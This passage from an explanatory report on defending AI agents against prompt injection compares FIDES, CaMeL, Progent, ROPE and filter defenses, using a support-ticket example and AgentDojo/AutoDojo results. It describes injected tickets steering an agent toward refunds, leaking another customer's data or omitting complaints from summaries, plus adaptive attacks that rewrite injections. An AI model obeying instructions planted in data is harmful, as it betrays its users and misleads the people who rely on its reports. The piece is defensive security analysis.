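The framework checks these labels before each tool call. It allows a consequential action, such as a refund, only if the decision to take it came from trusted data. It allows the assistant to send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

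With labels alone, the assistant could do almost nothing useful after opening the first ticket, because its whole context would become untrusted. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text from the model that plans the work:

1. The assistant fetches A's ticket. The framework stores the text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name, so the context remains trusted.
2. The planning model asks a second model to choose one of four priorities for the ticket. This quarantined model can read the text but has no tools.
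3. The planning model looks at the answer and sets the priority. The answer is untrusted, but its label also records that it can have only four values. An application can decide to accept such an answer, because it gives the attacker at most two bits of influence.
4. The quarantined model drafts a reply, which goes into another variable. The planning model sends it to A without reading it.

The planning model can read the ticket itself when a task requires it. The context then becomes untrusted, and the framework blocks the refund. If the ticket causes the planning model to add B's address to the reply, the framework blocks the reply too, because A is not allowed to read B's data. This assumes the application enforces the rule about readers on every reply. Costa and colleagues also describe a looser policy that allows exceptions when the context is trusted.

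Customer A can still get an undeserved "urgent", and the quarantined model may write a misleading draft. Some information can also leak through the assistant's decisions. For example, if the assistant alerts the security team only when a ticket mentions a break-in, anyone who sees the alert learns something about the ticket. FIDES tracks the data that goes into a message but not what an observer can infer from seeing that the assistant sent it.

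Costa and colleagues also tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its checks switched off, and none with the checks on. AgentDojo's own scoring showed three successes with the checks on, which the team rejected after reading the records. The cases the team rejected across all its tests include actions its policies permit and attacks that changed only the wording of an answer, so the zero means no attack broke the policies.

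The labels also gave FIDES an advantage that a real application would lack, because the team marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company has to label its fields before it knows where an attacker will write, and FIDES's guarantee does not apply to a field that the company wrongly trusts.

The checks were expensive in completed tasks. The figures below are percentages of tasks completed when there was no attack:

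| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Averaged across settings with equal weight, the completion rate fell from 84% without checks to 50% with FIDES. Hiding text in variables recovered some of the tasks that the checks alone would have blocked, except in travel, where GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, so part of the drop depends on the model and may shrink as models improve. The tested version did not restrict the quarantined model's answers to fixed values as in step 3. Doing so might have made more tasks possible.

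### CaMeL: a plan the ticket cannot change

CaMeL, another design from 2025, separates planning from untrusted data more strictly. As Ma and colleagues describe it, a privileged model writes a program from the user's request alone. A quarantined model extracts information from untrusted text but cannot call tools. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks where each argument came from and whether the security policy allows that source.

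For the three tickets, the privileged model would write a program that fetches each ticket, has the quarantined model choose a priority and draft a reply, and sends the reply to the ticket's author. Customer A's ticket cannot add a refund, or a step that looks up B's address for A's reply, because the program was complete before anyone opened the ticket. If the program passed B's data to A by mistake, a policy on where arguments come from could still block the message. As in FIDES, the quarantined model could still choose the wrong priority or write a false statement in the draft.

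This strictness rules out some ordinary requests. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, explain that a plan in CaMeL cannot depend on results the agent obtains along the way, while FIDES can let the planning model read a result and accept tighter limits afterwards. If the employee asks the assistant to do whatever a colleague's email requests, CaMeL cannot write the program, because the steps are in the email.

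### Attacks that adapt to the defense

Both AgentDojo evaluations above relied mainly on attacks written in advance. Shi and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks on Progent, which raised the attack success rate only slightly. In a broader test, AutoDojo, Ma and colleagues compared ten defenses using five models. A separate model rewrote each attack up to six times, with only the success rates of earlier versions as feedback. The AgentDojo part of the test combines 57 banking, Slack and travel tasks with attacks to make 389 cases.

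The table shows some of the results as percentages. PIGuard is a classifier that removes suspicious sentences, and DataFilter is a model that rewrites tool results to remove any instructions it finds. Like CaMeL, ROPE checks where sensitive arguments come from, but it does not require a complete plan in advance.

| Defense | GPT-4o-mini: tasks completed | GPT-4o-mini: fixed attack | GPT-4o-mini: adaptive attack | GPT-5.4-mini: tasks completed | GPT-5.4-mini: adaptive attack |
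|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 58.6 | 52.4 | 77.2 | 8.7 |
| Reminder | 68.4 | 39.3 | 40.4 | 80.7 | 2.1 |
| PIGuard | 43.9 | 0.0 | 28.0 | 47.4 | 5.1 |
| DataFilter | 64.9 | 12.6 | 33.4 | 71.9 | 4.6 |
| Progent | 63.2 | 8.2 | 7.7 | 73.7 | 1.5 |
| ROPE | 59.6 | 6.4 | 4.4 | 66.7 | 1.8 |
| CaMeL | 26.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 52.6 | 1.8 |

On GPT-4o-mini, the results clearly favor checks outside the model. PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but failed against more than a quarter of the adaptive ones, whereas the adaptive attacks gained nothing against Progent, ROPE or CaMeL. The figure for Progent may be too low, because the team wrote Progent's rules with one model while developing the attacks and with another in the final test. ROPE and AutoDojo share a first author, so an independent test of ROPE would be useful.

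With GPT-5.4-mini, a one-sentence reminder let 8 of the 389 attacks through and CaMeL let 7 through, but the agent completed 81% of its tasks with the reminder and only 53% with CaMeL. A company could reasonably prefer a better model with a reminder to CaMeL.

Two of the reminder's eight failures were in banking and six were in Slack, but all seven of CaMeL's were in travel. Under CaMeL, no attack succeeded in banking or Slack with any of the five models. Two of the travel attacks in AgentDojo only try to make the agent favor a certain hotel, and Shi and colleagues excluded these from their own test because Progent is not designed to stop them. Such attacks may explain CaMeL's failures, because its checks restrict tool calls, not recommendations.

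Six attempts are also few for an attacker. Ma and colleagues cite another team that broke most defenses based on prompts and filters in more than 90% of cases, using full knowledge of each defense and far greater resources. That team did not test defenses like Progent or CaMeL, so there is no equally severe test of these. But an attacker cannot change where a payee's account number came from by rewriting a ticket, however many times they try. The reminder may be enough for an assistant that only sorts tickets, but the small measured difference is weak evidence that the two defenses are equally safe for one that makes payments.

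### Who writes the rules

These guarantees hold only if the rules and labels are correct. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, a 2026 review of agent defenses, argues that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on rules that people write by hand and easily get wrong, and that a malicious tool result may cause an update that loosens those rules. The objection about updates seems to concern an earlier version of Progent, since the current one requires approval for any expansion of permissions. The objection about incorrect rules still applies, although a model now writes most of them.

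Letting a model write the rules saves work but can make them too strict. Ma and colleagues also used AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks in software development, shopping and daily life that are more open-ended. With Progent, the completion rate fell from 46.7% to 6.7% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 36.7% to 1.7% (one task) for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They did not run CaMeL on AgentDyn because CaMeL would have needed extensive policies for each group of tasks. In an earlier test by AgentDyn's creators, agents using CaMeL completed no tasks.

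Vague requests are part of the problem. If the employee asks the assistant to "deal with the new tickets", the tickets largely determine what it does. Adaptive attacks against the filters on GPT-4o-mini succeeded about half the time when the user left the choice of action to outside text, but at most about a fifth of the time when the request specified everything. Progent mostly avoided this pattern, partly because it often allowed only reading when the request was vague, which protects the user but may leave the task undone. A company can reduce the problem by defining "triage" in advance as a few permitted actions, so that neither the employee nor a model has to work out the rules each time.

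Even perfect permission rules depend on tools that work as described. FIDES was designed on the assumption that tools and their descriptions are trustworthy, so its checks would not have exposed the recipient that postmark-mcp secretly added to each email.

### Permitted actions and misleading text

Chu warns that harm can come from a combination of actions that are each authorized. Labels partly address this because they stay with the data from one action to the next. Reading B's account and replying to A are both permitted, but FIDES can block the combination that would reveal B's address. Labels do not help when the harm involves no forbidden flow of data, as when a false claim in a ticket raises the ticket's priority. Progent has the same limit, even if its rules permit exactly what the user, the agent and the task all allow.

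None of the three designs ensures that the text people read is true. If the employee asks for a summary of the tickets, the quarantined model may follow an instruction to leave out a complaint. FIDES could require every argument of a tool call to be trusted, but then the assistant could not send a summary of any customer's ticket. Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as harmless by default, which is risky when the employee relies on a summary to approve a refund.

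A more practical reply is to show where the answer came from. In FIDES, the final answer keeps its label, so the application could warn that the answer depends on a customer's text and link to the ticket. This would help an employee who checks the source, but it would not stop someone from believing the summary. In the tests described earlier, models resisted instructions to misrepresent a source less than half the time.

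### Fewer tasks or fewer approvals

CaMeL reduced the completion rate on AgentDojo by 25 to 51 percentage points, depending on the model, while Progent reduced it by 4 to 11 points. Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, reply that such comparisons are unfair to designs like FIDES and CaMeL. In practice, an agent without these checks usually asks a person before it does anything consequential, but benchmarks do not count those requests. They propose measuring the share of tasks that an agent completes with at most k requests for approval:

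TCR@k = tasks completed with at most k approvals ÷ all tasks

Earlier studies compared protected agents that were allowed no human approvals (k = 0) with unprotected agents that had, in effect, unlimited approvals. If a person can approve calls that the policy would block, a blocked call requires some of that person's attention but does not end the task. With approvals allowed, basic label checks reduced the number of approvals on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks.

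The team also built an agent called Prudentia on top of FIDES. Its planning model receives the policies and labels, so it can avoid steps that would need approval. Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks without approvals than FIDES did, and reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. On WASP, a second benchmark in which no plan depends on untrusted data, Prudentia needed no approvals.

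Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action based on it. If a manager's email lists ten changes to customer accounts, the employee can read the email and endorse it once, and the assistant can then make all ten changes without asking again. But a malicious sentence in an endorsed email also becomes trusted, so one careless endorsement can authorize ten actions.

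The experiments do not measure this risk, because they ran without attacks and assumed that a person would approve every necessary request. The Claude Code figures described earlier are mixed evidence, since people approved most of the dangerous commands but rejected whole plans much more often than single actions. People may therefore give one endorsement more thought than ten approvals, but this needs testing with malicious emails.

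### The Agent Control Standard

Developers have to connect any of these checks to a particular agent framework. Microsoft points out that general-purpose policy engines can reliably determine, for example, whether an account may read a record, but they have no model of how an agent works. They do not specify when to run the check, what information to collect first, or how to make the framework enforce the result.

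The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* attempts to define these connections. It specifies how agent platforms expose middleware hooks, which are points where outside code can inspect the agent's next action and enforce a policy. A company could then write one set of rules and use it with several frameworks. For the support assistant, a hook before each tool call could run Progent's rules, and the assistant would not need any information about them.

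Conforming to the standard does not guarantee that a product's rules are correct or that it checks much. According to Pillar Security, which contributed to version 0.1.0, the mandatory core is small. Tracking where data came from is one of several optional layers, so a conforming product may be unable to enforce a policy like FIDES's. Buyers should therefore ask which layers a product implements.

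The creators donated the standard to OWASP, which announced the donation in September 2026. According to a release on Business Wire, the standard is open-source and vendor-neutral, with no single company in control. Still, Zenity, which sells security products for agents, has a prominent role. TechIntelPro names two of the coordinators, and both work there. One of them, Michael Bargury, helped create the standard.

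There is little documented adoption of the standard. OWASP's announcement quotes supportive companies but names no agent platform that has implemented it. An endorsement from a security vendor is not evidence that the hooks work in a deployed agent, or that a policy written for one framework has the same effect in another.

Reports of adoption can also be misleading because Microsoft has published an Agent Control Specification, which has the same initials as OWASP's specification. Microsoft uses it in version 5.0 of its Agent Governance Toolkit and lists CrewAI, which makes an agent framework, as a partner. This is evidence of adoption only for Microsoft's specification. A company that sees "ACS support" in a product description needs to find out which one the product supports.
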